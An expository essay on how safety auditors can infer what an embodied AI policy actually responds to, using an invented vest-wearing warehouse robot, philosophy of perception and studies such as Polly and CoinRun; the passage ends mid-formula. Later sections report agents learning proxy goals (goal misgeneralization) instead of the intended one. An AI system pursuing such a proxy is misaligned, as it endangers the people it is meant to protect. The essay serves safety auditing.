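# Inferring what an embodied AI system perceives from its behaviour, for safety auditing

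## What it means to say that a robot perceives something

Embodied AI deals with machines that sense and act in the physical world under the control of a learned program, such as delivery robots, security patrol robots, care robots in homes for the elderly and self-driving cars. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks and policy, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) list accidental physical harm among the main dangers of such machines. One cause they name is a mismatch between a machine's training data and the world in which it works. Anyone judging whether a robot is safe therefore needs to know what it responds to in its surroundings. Engineers and journalists usually describe this as perception, saying that the car saw the cyclist or the robot did not notice the child. Such statements combine several claims that need different evidence.

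### From sensors to movement

A robot's sensors turn physical quantities into numbers. A camera produces a grid of brightness and colour values. A laser scanner sends out light and produces a set of distances to whatever reflected it. Other sensors measure the robot's own joint angles and speed. A *policy* is the learned function that turns these readings, together with any instruction or memory, into actions such as wheel speeds or arm movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

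$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for a written instruction and $q_t$ for the state of the robot's body. Given these, the policy assigns probabilities to possible sequences of the next $H$ actions, and the robot carries out one such sequence, called a "chunk". Chunks help because a large model may compute only a few times a second, while the motors need commands tens of times a second. Chunks can be long. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting the failures of such policies, gives a length of 50 actions for the robot model π0. If a robot finishes each chunk before it processes a new image, the later actions in the chunk are based on an out-of-date image.

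A robot's movements change its sensor readings, which in turn affect its next actions. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. It makes the robot's behaviour harder to interpret than a reflex in a laboratory, where the experimenter alone controls the stimulus. For example, a robot that slows down near people collects more images of them than one that hurries past, and a robot that turns away from a shelf loses sight of whatever was beside it.

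### Systems that list objects and systems that output only movements

In a conventional robot, perception, planning and control are separate components. The perception component outputs a list of detected objects with their positions ("person, four metres ahead"), a planner chooses a path around them, and a controller drives the wheels. If the robot hits somebody, an auditor can check whether the logged list included a person at that moment.

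An entry that reads "person" in the robot's list of detected objects shows only that a detector produced that label. The detector is usually a learned program, and it may have learned to attach the label to a certain kind of clothing rather than to people. A modular design at least confines this problem to one component, which engineers can test separately with thousands of photographs.

An *end-to-end* policy has no such list. It maps sensor readings directly to movements. The best-known recent examples are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots at work. RT-2, the first VLA, output its movements as text tokens, the units in which a language model writes words. By Kadam and Parsa's count, most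 recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing VLAs automatically, describes how they combine images, instruction and body state in one internal representation. Something in that representation may correspond to a person in the aisle, but the policy doesn't have to output a label for it. A policy also doesn't need a separate planner or a model that predicts what will happen next; *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats both as optional.

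Some designs, such as hierarchical VLAs, fall between the two. In a hierarchical VLA, a high-level model produces a readable intermediate step, such as a short verbal subtask or a path drawn on the image, and a second policy turns that step into movement. The intermediate step is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't capture everything that steers the robot. In Kadam and Parsa's formula for these systems, the second policy also receives the camera images, so it can react to things that aren't in the step.

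With an end-to-end system, the auditor has to infer perception from movement, and successful movement is weak evidence. Kadam and Parsa describe a test of two models, OpenVLA and π0, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Both models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard scenes. In a variant called LIBERO-PRO, researchers moved the objects slightly away from their training positions, and both models dropped to 0%. A later model, π0.5, did better but still succeeded only 38% of the time on one group of tasks. The arm may have learned where the object usually was. The drop to 0% doesn't prove this, because it doesn't show exactly what the models were responding to, but it does rule out the explanation that an observer of the standard trials would have given, that the arm saw the object and reached for it.

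### An invented warehouse robot

In an invented example, a wheeled robot carries goods between the racks of a warehouse. It has a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances in a single horizontal plane at about shin height, so a person standing in front of it appears in the laser data as two short curves, one for each leg. A learned end-to-end policy turns the camera images and laser distances into speed and steering. The warehouse requires high-visibility vests, so everyone in the training data wore one. In daily use the robot slows down whenever somebody comes near, and its operators say it sees people.

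Their explanation is one of several possible ones. The policy may instead respond to the workers' bright vests, to anything that moves, since the workers usually move and the racks don't, or to a pair of leg-shaped curves in the laser data. Each of these is a *cue*, a feature of the sensor input that carries information about something in the world. In this warehouse, all of these cues accompany people nearly all the time, so a year of uneventful operation would look much the same whichever explanation were true.

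Then a visitor walks in without a vest. If the policy responds to people, motion or legs, the robot slows down. If it responds to vests, the robot drives on at full speed. If the visitor then stops in the aisle to read a label, a policy that depends on motion loses its cue too, and the robot speeds up again towards the visitor. The vest is a *proxy*, something that appeared alongside the intended cue in training and that the policy responds to instead.

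### Four claims in one sentence

"The robot sees the person" can mean any of the following.

1. Information about the person reaches the sensors. The visitor is inside the camera's field of view, with enough light, and no rack blocks the way.
2. The information is *encoded*: an analyst could read it out of the system's internal state.
3. The information is *used*: changing it there would change the action.
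4. The system uses it reliably enough for safety, across the places, conditions and users for which its makers mean it to be safe (its *operating domain*).

A system cannot use information it has not encoded, and it cannot encode information that never reached it, unless memory or another cue supplies it. But a system can receive information without encoding it, or encode it without using it. Kadam and Parsa report that many of the models tested on LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of the robot-arm tasks, largely ignored the written instruction. The instruction was certainly among the inputs but made little difference to what the arm did, which illustrates the gap between the first claim and the third. The 38% result for π0.5 shows why the fourth claim needs its own evidence. A policy that copes with a moved object in some trials and fails in most may well be using the object's position,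 but that would not make it safe to stand next to.

Behaviour is most directly evidence of whether a robot used information. If the invented robot slows down for the visitor, and the auditor has made sure that nothing else in the scene could have caused it, then the information must have reached the sensors, been encoded and been used. If the robot does not slow down, the auditor learns much less, because the failure could have occurred at any of the earlier steps, or the policy could have used the information and still produced the wrong speed. Distinguishing information that was only encoded from information that was also used generally requires access to the system's internal state.

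"Perceives" and "sees" are shorthand here for some combination of the four claims, none of which is about conscious experience. One can study how well a thermostat responds to temperature without asking whether it feels warm. Similarly, a person who thinks that no machine could ever have experiences can accept all four claims.

### Tracking

The strongest thing that behaviour can show is that a system *tracks* something. A system tracks something if its behaviour follows that thing across stated conditions, even when individual cues are separated from it. The invented robot would track people if it slowed down for them whether or not they wore vests, whether they were walking or standing still, and whether their legs were in the laser plane or behind a trolley.

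Under this definition, the conditions are part of the claim, so "the robot tracks people" is incomplete until we specify where and in what light. A robot can track people through cues alone, as its policy receives only light and laser distances, just as human eyes receive only light. However, its tracking behaviour must not depend entirely on any one cue.

A tracking claim can also fail in two ways. The robot may slow down for a vest on a hook, which is a false alarm, or fail to slow down for a visitor, which is a miss. In a warehouse, a false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds, but a miss may seriously injure someone.

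### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have argued about a very similar problem for decades, and their standard example is a frog. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move, but will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat. The experimenters recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while moving objects in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres responded to small objects with curved outlines. Such a fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

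The same recordings bear on the four claims. Another group of fibres kept firing after an edge moved into view and stopped. So the optic nerve carried some information about stationary things, even though the frog did not feed on them. Lettvin and colleagues were careful to allow for this, writing that the frog "does not seem to see or, at any rate, is not concerned with" stationary detail. They could not have determined from behaviour alone whether the frog failed to see that detail or was just not concerned with it.

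The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* presents Jerry Fodor's version of the difficulty in deciding whether the frog perceives flies or small dark moving dots. Suppose, contrary to fact, that in the frog's pond all flies, and only flies, are small dark moving things. Then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so we cannot tell from the usefulness of the behaviour which of them the frog's internal signal is about. Philosophers call this the *indeterminacy of content*. The invented warehouse is close to Fodor's example because every person in it wears a vest.

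Most answers in this literature are based on a mechanism's *function*, roughly what natural selection or learning favoured it for doing. They differ on which function counts.

Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition holds with probability one whenever the state occurs. He saw a problem in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby leads them up to their deaths. This could be called an error about oxygen, but one can equally say that the magnets indicated magnetic north, and did so correctly. Dretske replied that determinate content requires a creature that can learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of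 nearer signals could be what it represents. If it had only two ways, say magnetism and light, one could still maintain that it represents "north or darkness".

The reply shows an auditor why a second way of detecting people helps and why it may not be enough. If the invented robot slows down for legs as well as vests, it will still run into a visitor without a vest who is in a wheelchair and whose legs are above the laser plane. Dretske's notion of indication also excludes only false alarms, while the auditor is mainly worried about misses. If nobody ever hangs up a vest, a vest signal indicates a person with probability one, even if the robot drives into somebody who isn't wearing one.

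Ruth Millikan looks instead at the mechanism that acts on the signal. The frog's prey-catching system survived because it fed frogs, which it did only when the tongue landed on food. On her account, the signal means that frog food is present, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander looks at what causes the signal. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. She concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving, and that the frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake. Others combine the two accounts, and Daniel Dennett thinks it does no harm to leave the signal's exact meaning indeterminate.

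On a Millikan-style answer, the warehouse robot's signal would be about people, because training rewarded slowing down for people. On a Neander-style answer, it would be about vests, if the policy is sensitive only to vests. The two answers differ on whether the robot misperceived the visitor, but not on what happens to the visitor.

Paul Pietroski illustrates the same point more vividly with imaginary creatures called "kimu". They are drawn to red things, which leads them up a hill every morning and so, by luck, away from the predators in the valley. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's internal state is about the absence of predators. Pietroski thinks this is absurd and proposes a test. If someone plants a red flag among the predators, the kimu will eagerly approach them. Whether Pietroski or Millikan is right about content, an auditor would want to run this test before a kimu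 was released.

### What an auditor has to settle

An auditor does not need to settle the philosophers' question, only to rule out the rival explanations under which someone would be hurt. One is that the hypothetical robot responds to vests, in which case it would not stop for visitors without them. Another is that it responds to motion, in which case it would not stop for people standing still. The auditor does not need to determine whether it responds only to people or also to tailor's dummies, because a needless stop for a dummy injures nobody in a slow warehouse.

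The manufacturer's name for a component does not establish what the robot perceives. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a thing can have a function without being able to perform it, as a diseased gland still has the function of secreting a hormone that it no longer secretes. "Pedestrian detection" on a specification sheet is a function in this sense, so an auditor still needs to find out what the component does.

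Whether a rival explanation of a robot's behaviour implies a danger depends on the operating domain. A self-driving car that brakes hard on a motorway for a picture of a person on the back of a lorry may cause a collision behind it, so an auditor assessing the car for motorway use must determine whether it responds to people or to anything that looks like a person.

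## Listing the things a system could be responding to

Before the first trial, it is worth listing everything a system could be responding to, because a test can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of. An auditor who hears that the warehouse robot sees people will test it with people. If they are all staff, they will all be wearing vests. The robot will pass, but the auditor still won't know whether it was responding to the people or to their vests.

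An auditor can start the list with the features of a robot's camera images and laser readings that appear when people are present in its surroundings. The robot's training data can then be used to narrow the list to features the policy could have learned to tell apart.

### Information in the surroundings

Textbooks on vision usually begin by noting that infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could have produced the same flat image, so the perceiver has to supply the rest from prior knowledge. The psychologist James Gibson thought this was the wrong place to begin. In *Information is where you find it*, a sympathetic review, Warren reconstructs Gibson's view as the hypothesis that whenever an animal succeeds in perceiving some property of its environment, there is a pattern in the light (or sound, or electric field) that is *specific* to that property. Given the laws of physics and the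 ordinary conditions of the animal's niche, the pattern occurs only when the property is there. Gibson's followers call such patterns *invariants* because they stay the same while distance, lighting or viewpoint changes.

One of Warren's examples is an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which surrounds itself with a weak electric field. Nearby objects distort the field and cast a kind of shadow on the fish's skin. The shadow's width is a poor guide to an object's distance because it also grows with the object's size. Gerhard von der Emde and his colleagues found that the shadow's steepest slope divided by its peak strength varies with distance but hardly at all with the size, shape or material of most objects. They trained fish to swim to the nearer of two objects, and the fish chose much as this ratio predicted. Metal spheres are an exception to the pattern, since a sphere 3 cm away produces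 the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away, and the fish misjudged the distance of spheres by the same 1.5 cm. This does the fish little harm, because perfect metal spheres are rare in its rivers. An auditor has to find which objects the robot would similarly misjudge and check whether its warehouse contains any.

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of Gibson's generation, thought instead that cues are usually only probable signs of things, and he measured how good a sign each one is. The *ecological validity* of a cue, or *cue validity*, is the correlation between the cue and the property it stands for, across a representative sample of the situations the animal lives in. He distinguished this from how much the animal relies on the cue. A bright vest has a validity close to 1 in the warehouse and close to 0 on a beach, and neither figure shows whether the robot uses it. An auditor can estimate a cue's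 validity from records of the site, without running the robot.

A single correlation can hide the error that matters. Suppose the robot meets people 10,000 times in a year, and in ten of those encounters the person is a visitor without a vest. The person then wears a vest in 99.9% of encounters, which makes the vest an excellent cue by Brunswik's standard. But if the robot relied on vests to detect people, it would miss the ten visitors.

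Warren describes a demonstration in which Michael Kalish trained a small neural network to catch a ball and varied how closely its visual input correlated with the ball's landing place. The number of training rounds the network needed began to fall once the correlation passed 0.90 and fell steeply above 0.95. Warren takes this to show that even simple learners converge quickly on specific information. But the network had no information about why the correlation was high, so a learner of this kind would presumably converge just as quickly on an incidental cue, such as vests, if it correlated as closely.

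### Responding to what the path allows

In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson introduces the word *affordance* for what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords support if it is roughly horizontal, flat, large enough and rigid relative to the animal's weight, so a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Gibson claims that affordances are what we normally perceive, and that we can perceive what we can do with a thing without classifying it.

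This adds a possibility that the operators' description, "it sees people", leaves out. The warehouse robot may slow down because something is blocking its path, whether that is a person or a crate. Such a robot would slow down for a visitor without a vest in the middle of the aisle, but not for somebody standing beside the aisle who is about to step into it.

Even when a system clearly perceives an affordance, there is a further question about which cue it uses. With Suzanne Whang, Warren asked large and small adults to walk through gaps of different widths. Both groups began to turn their shoulders when the gap was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. When they only looked at the gap and judged whether they could walk straight through, both drew the line at 1.16. The eye can obtain the width of a gap in units of the viewer's own eye height:

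$$\frac{G}{E} = \frac{2\tan\beta}{\tan\alpha}$$

$G$ is the width of the gap, $E$ is eye height, $\beta$ is half the visual angle that the gap takes up, and $\alpha$ is the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the gap. The formula assumes that the gap stands on the same floor as the viewer, so the experimenters secretly raised the floor on the far side of a viewing screen. This made $\alpha$ smaller and the computed width larger. The participants then judged narrower gaps to be passable, and the size of the shift was almost exactly as predicted.

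A robot that judged gaps in this way would depend on its camera's height. If the manufacturer put the same policy on a lower chassis, the robot would overestimate the width of every gap. Bumblebees also have to judge gaps, but eye height doesn't help them in flight. According to Warren, they turn sideways in gaps narrower than about two wingspans, and before entering they hover and swing from side to side, apparently to measure the gap by the movement of its edges. Two systems can show the same skill using different cues, so an auditor can't simply reuse a list of cues made for another robot.

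Some systems avoid obstacles without picking them out as objects. Honeybees in a striped corridor drift away from the wall with the faster-moving stripes, because they steer by balancing the speed of image motion on their left and right. Duchon and Warren built a mobile robot on this principle. Nearby obstacles produce faster image motion, so the robot veers away from them and looks as though it has seen them. A plain surface produces little measurable motion, however near it is. For such a robot, a person in plain dark clothes against a dark wall might be hard to distinguish from open space.

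### Time to contact

Gibson noted that an approaching surface magnifies explosively in the image just before a collision, an effect that psychologists call *looming*. David Lee later drew attention to a simple quantity behind it. Suppose that an object of width $s$ is at distance $d$ and the gap is closing at a constant speed $v$. For small angles, the object's visual angle is

$$\theta = \frac{s}{d}$$

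Since $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, the angle grows at the rate

$$\dot\theta = \frac{s\,v}{d^2}$$

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{s}{d}\cdot\frac{d^2}{s\,v} = \frac{d}{v}$$

This is the time left until contact. The width cancels out, so a system can get the time to contact from a camera even if it doesn't know the object's size, distance or speed. Related quantities also appear in explanations of how people catch fly balls.

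Suppose the invented robot drives at 1 m/s towards an adult 0.5 m wide who is standing still, and starts to brake 4 m away. At least four rules fit that observation. The robot may brake at a distance of 4 m, when the adult's visual angle reaches 0.125 radians, when that angle grows by about 0.031 radians per second, or when 4 seconds remain before a collision. If the speed or the width changes, the rules no longer all give the same braking distance. The table lists the distance for each rule.

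| Rule the robot may follow | Adult, 1 m/s | Adult, 2 m/s | Child 0.3 m wide, 1 m/s | Child, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| Visual angle | 4 m | 4 m | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| Growth rate of the angle | 4 m | 5.7 m | 3.1 m | 4.4 m |
| Time to contact | 4 m | 8 m | 4 m | 8 m |

If the robot slows by 0.5 m/s every second, it needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s and 4 m to stop from 2 m/s. From 2 m/s, it would stop just as it reached the child under the distance rule, but would still be moving at about 1.3 m/s under the angle rule.

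The time-to-contact rule can fail when the robot is following someone, even though it looks like the safest rule in the table. If the robot follows half a metre behind a person walking at 1 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the time to contact is infinite and the robot doesn't brake. If the person then stops, the robot needs a metre to stop but has only half a metre. An auditor who listed only "responds to how close people are" would miss all of this.

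### An objection to Gibson

In *How Direct Is Visual Perception?* (1981), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that Gibson put too few limits on what counts as an invariant. If an invariant is any pattern specific to the perceived property, one can "explain" the perception of anything by supposing an invariant for it. On this account, people recognise shoes because they pick up the property of being a shoe. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted some independent limit on what a perceiver can pick up. They also argued that, strictly speaking, a visual system detects a property of the light. It must use the connection between the light and the layout of the room to get from one to the other, and that is what other psychologists mean by inference.

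Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Ecological Laws of Perceiving and Acting*, that laws of nature limit what an animal can directly perceive. An animal can directly perceive a property only if a law connects that property with a pattern that reaches the animal, and the law may hold only within the animal's niche. One of their examples was the shark, which finds fish buried in sand by their electric fields. Adrianus Kalmijn had shown that sharks also attack buried electrodes that produce a similar field. Such fields accompany food in the shark's niche, which does not include experimenters' electrodes.

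For an audit, Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an independent limit is sound. An entry on the list should name a measurable pattern in the sensor readings, and "the robot picks up the presence of people" doesn't. Whether to call the next step inference matters much less, because it doesn't affect where the robot stops. The reply by Turvey and colleagues adds that a cue is good only within a niche. But a warehouse's vest rule is not a law of nature, so the auditor needs a way to state exactly which regularities a cue depends on.

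### Polly and its habitat

Ian Horswill worked out such a method on a real robot, Polly, which roamed a floor of the MIT AI Laboratory looking for visitors and offered them tours (Horswill, 1993). Visitors accepted by waving a foot, because the camera could see only their legs and feet. Fifteen times a second, Polly took a 64-by-48-pixel image and marked the places where brightness changed sharply. In each column, it then found the lowest mark and treated its height as the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. Its forward speed was proportional to the distance straight ahead minus a stopping distance, so if somebody walked up to it aggressively, the speed became negative and Polly backed away. An onlooker might well have said that Polly saw the person and felt crowded.

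The method worked because of two facts about the building. The carpet had no visible texture, so anything with an edge was probably an object (the *background-texture constraint*). The floor was flat and obstacles rested on it, so objects further away appeared higher in the image (the *ground-plane constraint*).

Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, turns this into a general procedure. One starts with a more general system, here a pair of cameras that measures depth, and replaces its parts one by one with cheaper ones. Each replacement preserves the behaviour provided that some constraint $C_i$ on the environment holds. Horswill calls the set of environments in which a system works its *habitat*. If $H_g$ is the habitat of the general system and $H_s$ that of the specialised one, then

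$$H_s \supseteq H_g \cap C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

The simpler system works wherever the general system works and all the constraints hold. It may also work elsewhere, so a broken constraint is a reason to test the robot but doesn't prove that it will fail.

Polly's recorded failures match the constraints closely. It braked for reflections of the ceiling lights on the building's very shiny ninth floor. It also braked for strong shadows and for boundaries between carpets of different colours. These were all false alarms caused by edges on the floor that didn't belong to an object. In some areas at Brown University, the boundary between floor and wall was too faint for the edge detector, which is a more dangerous error because the robot could miss the wall. The ground-plane constraint can also cause dangerous errors. A shelf that juts out at head height appears higher in the image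 than an object on the floor at the same distance, so a robot relying on this constraint would judge the shelf to be further away than it is.

Horswill fixed Polly's problem with carpet boundaries by having the robot recognise them as it approached and ignore horizontal lines there. A repair like this adds an entry to an auditor's list, because a plank lying across the corridor also produces a horizontal line, which Polly could ignore in the same place.

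Polly's place recognition is an even clearer example. Polly recognised the kitchen by comparing the camera image with stored pictures, and it succeeded in eight of ten trials going west and all ten going east. When somebody moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, it failed completely going west. An observer could have watched Polly announce the kitchen for weeks without suspecting that recognition depended on the bottles.

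The procedure is more limited for learned policies. Horswill had written Polly's program, so he could derive each step. Nobody wrote the steps of an end-to-end policy, so an auditor of the warehouse robot can only list constraints that a plausible, computationally simple rule would need. For example, a rule based on the laser alone would work only if everybody in the building had something recognisable at shin height.

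### Regularities that people maintain

Some regularities in an environment, unlike the flatness of a floor, last only because people maintain them. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill give the example of sterility in a hospital, which is important but invisible. Staff treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. This works because everyone follows the same routines, whether or not a patient needs them that day. Agre and Horswill call an environment described together with such conventions a *lifeworld*. They consider this close to Gibson's idea, but they think that perception has a causal explanation and that its categories are largely cultural, whereas Gibson treated the categories as biological.

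Their formal account describes an environment as a set of states and a set of actions that turn one state into another, and a policy as a function from states to actions. A *projection* $\pi$ simplifies the world by discarding details of the state. It counts as a *simple reduction* if each action $a$ in the simplified world has a counterpart $a'$ in the full one such that, for every full state $s'$,

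$$\pi(a'(s')) = a(\pi(s'))$$

When acting and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then acting, a solution to the simplified problem carries over to the full one. TOAST, a program that simulates a short-order cook, relies on this. It keeps no plan in memory and works on whichever unfinished egg comes first in a fixed order. The proof that this finishes an egg assumes that no new unfinished egg appears ahead of the current one. A second cook who kept adding fresh eggs at the front could keep TOAST from ever finishing any of them.

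In the warehouse, the full state includes where everybody is and what they are wearing, but a policy that relies on vests to detect people uses a simplified state that records only the vests. An empty aisle and an aisle containing a visitor without a vest have the same simplified state, although driving on is safe in only the empty one. The simplification is harmless only as long as nobody is in an aisle without a vest.

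Everyone in the warehouse wears a vest because there is a sign on the door, a box of spare vests and a supervisor who insists on them. If management drops the rule for office staff who cross the warehouse to reach the canteen, the robot becomes more dangerous without any change to its software. Safety standards for automated vehicles require makers to describe the operating domain. A description used to support a claim about perception has to include the conventions that keep a cue such as the vest reliable, as well as the lighting and the floor.

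### Cues that never came apart in training

A system's surroundings contain many things it could be responding to. The training data help to rule some of them out, or at least to show which remain possible. If two cues agreed in every training example, no example penalised the policy for following the wrong one.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, make this precise for VLAs that ignore their instructions. A recording of a robot at work contains many images but usually a single instruction, and the image often gives the instruction away. If there is a drawer in view, the task is probably to open or close it. Let $a$ be the action, $\ell$ the instruction and $v$ the image. The entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the instruction remains once one has seen the image. The mutual information $I(a;\ell \mid v)$ measures how much the instruction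 then adds to one's knowledge of the action. By definition,

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

because entropy is never negative. The same quantity also equals $H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell)$, which is the difference between the lowest training loss that a policy can reach from images alone and the lowest it can reach with the instruction as well. So if images nearly determine instructions, a policy that ignores instructions loses almost nothing in training.

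This derivation also works when $\ell$ is not an instruction. Let $b$ be whether a human body is in view and $u$ whether a vest is in view. Then $I(a;b \mid u) \le H(b \mid u)$, and the right-hand side is zero if every body in the data wore a vest and every vest was on a body. It is also zero when $b$ and $u$ are exchanged, so the data do not distinguish between the two cues.

A few exceptions don't change this much. Suppose that one in a thousand images without a vest contains a person. The entropy is then about 0.011 bits, which is the most a policy could gain per vestless image, on average, by learning to recognise people without vests. Learning this would barely change the training loss, which is averaged over all the images, but the safety of a visitor without a vest depends on it.

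The bound shows that a model can take the shortcut and do nearly as well in training, but not that training will produce such a model. To conclude that the trained model ignores language, Xu and colleagues also have to assume that training leads to the simpler of two nearly equal solutions. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this assumption, reporting that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. The assumption is also plausible for vests, because a large patch of fluorescent yellow is surely easier to learn than the human body in all its postures. But it remains a guess until somebody tests the robot.

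Pretraining on internet photographs may not protect a model from this, even if millions of those photographs show people without vests. According to Xu and colleagues, further training on robot data can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Even if the model retains the distinction, the new training does little to make the policy use it.

### Causal confusion and CoinRun

Researchers met this problem before VLAs existed. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine imagine a car that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the car may learn to brake only when the light is on, and so fail to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered, the car would have to learn when to brake from its view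 of the road.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. The policy could then predict the expert's recorded actions well and still perform worse when it acted on its own. In the recordings, the expert's previous action was usually a good guide to the next one, so the policy tended to repeat itself when the previous action was its own. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar failure in simulated cars, which would stop and then stay stopped because stationary cars in the training data usually remained stationary in the next moment.

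Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) later disputed this diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They argue that this is the familiar problem of a policy's own actions taking it into situations unlike those in its training data, made worse when those actions feed back into its inputs, and that it involves no special confusion about causes. They also found that common benchmarks were too simple to show the harder forms of the problem. The dispute matters for choosing a remedy, but on either account the robot's own recent motion belongs on the auditor's list. When human operators drove the warehouse robot, they slowed down over several seconds, so in most images of a slowdown the robot was already slow.

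The best-known case in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of from recordings, comes from a video game called CoinRun, in which the player avoids enemies and pits to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere in new levels, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the wall, which suggests it had learned a goal other than reaching the coin. The result doesn't fully settle what that goal was, since an agent that heads for the wall and one that keeps moving right behave alike on most levels.

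The same researchers found that placing the coin randomly in a small percentage of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it. This suggests that an auditor should count the training examples in which two cues conflict, but no particular count is enough for every system. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed that training for the highest average reward can leave an agent pursuing a proxy goal when the levels that would expose it are rare. In theory, the agent avoids this problem if training concentrates on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In experiments with simple grid worlds, such methods did better than ordinary training but did not always find the ideal policy.

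### A list for the warehouse robot

For the invented robot, the auditor walks round the warehouse, reads its rules and counts how often each pair of cues disagreed in the training data. The result might look like this.

| What the robot may respond to | Why it accompanied people in training | Where the two part | What would happen then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright vests | Site rule | Visitor without a vest; vest on a hook | Miss; needless stop |
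| Movement in the image | Workers rarely stand still | Person reading a label | Miss |
| Two leg-shaped curves in the laser data | Everybody walked, with legs uncovered | Wheelchair user; person behind a trolley | Miss |
| Anything blocking the path | The robot met people in the aisles | Person about to step out from the side | Late braking |
| Visual angle | All were adults of similar width | Child; adult standing side-on | Late braking |
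| Distance alone | Operators drove at one speed | Robot at a higher speed | Late braking |
| Aisle lights coming on | Sensors switch them on when somebody enters | Aisle that is always lit | Miss |
| Certain places | People gathered at the packing stations | Person in a disused aisle | Miss |
| Its own recent slowing | Operators slowed gradually | Person who appears suddenly at full speed | Late braking or a miss |

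Auditors would think to list entries like the lights only after visiting the site, not from reading the robot's specification alone.

A policy may combine several entries or switch between them. Warren and his colleagues found that people do something similar. They had volunteers walk to a target in virtual reality while shifting the pattern of image motion 10 degrees away from the true walking direction. With a single target in the dark, the volunteers steered by where the target was. They relied more and more on the image motion as the experimenters added textured surfaces. A robot could likewise use vests in good light and the laser in poor light.

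Nine entries can form 511 combinations, too many to test one by one. The auditor can begin with realistic scenes that lack several cues at once. For example, four cues are missing when a visitor in a wheelchair, without a vest, has stopped in an aisle that is always lit.

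## What can be learned by watching without intervening

An auditor usually has recordings of a robot at work before anyone allows experiments on it. The warehouse robot logs its speed, steering and sensor readings, so a year of ordinary work is already on file. Such recordings can show that a robot behaves differently when people are present, but it is much harder to tell from them which of the nine entries on the auditor's list caused the difference. People who watch recordings often settle on a wrong explanation.

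### Watching a person hold a knot in place

Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, measured how well viewers infer what somebody is trying to do when the experimenters already know the person's aim. In their video, two people hold pens in opposite loops of a rubber band with a knot in the middle, and both pens draw on a whiteboard. The person on the right moves freely. The person on the left has been privately told to keep the knot over a dot in the centre of the board. Whenever the right-hand pen moves, the left-hand pen has to move the opposite way to keep the knot still, and the line it draws looks a little like two kangaroos boxing.

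At a university open day, 102 visitors watched the 32-second clip and wrote down what they thought the person on the left was supposed to be doing. None got it right. Many thought the person was drawing something, copying the other person, or doing the opposite. In an online version, which mentioned the knot in its instructions, 26 of 203 people new to the demonstration answered correctly. In a third study, five of the 40 people told to watch the knot were right, as were four of the 39 told to watch the pen. Willett and colleagues conclude that inattention does not explain the wrong answers. However, people in the knot group rated the time they had spent looking at the knot at only 4.8 out of 10 on average, so this was a fairly weak test.

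Some of the wrong answers were reasonable. Let $v$ and $d$ be the positions of the left and right pens, measured from the dot. In the researchers' model of the task, the position of the knot is

$$k = v + d$$

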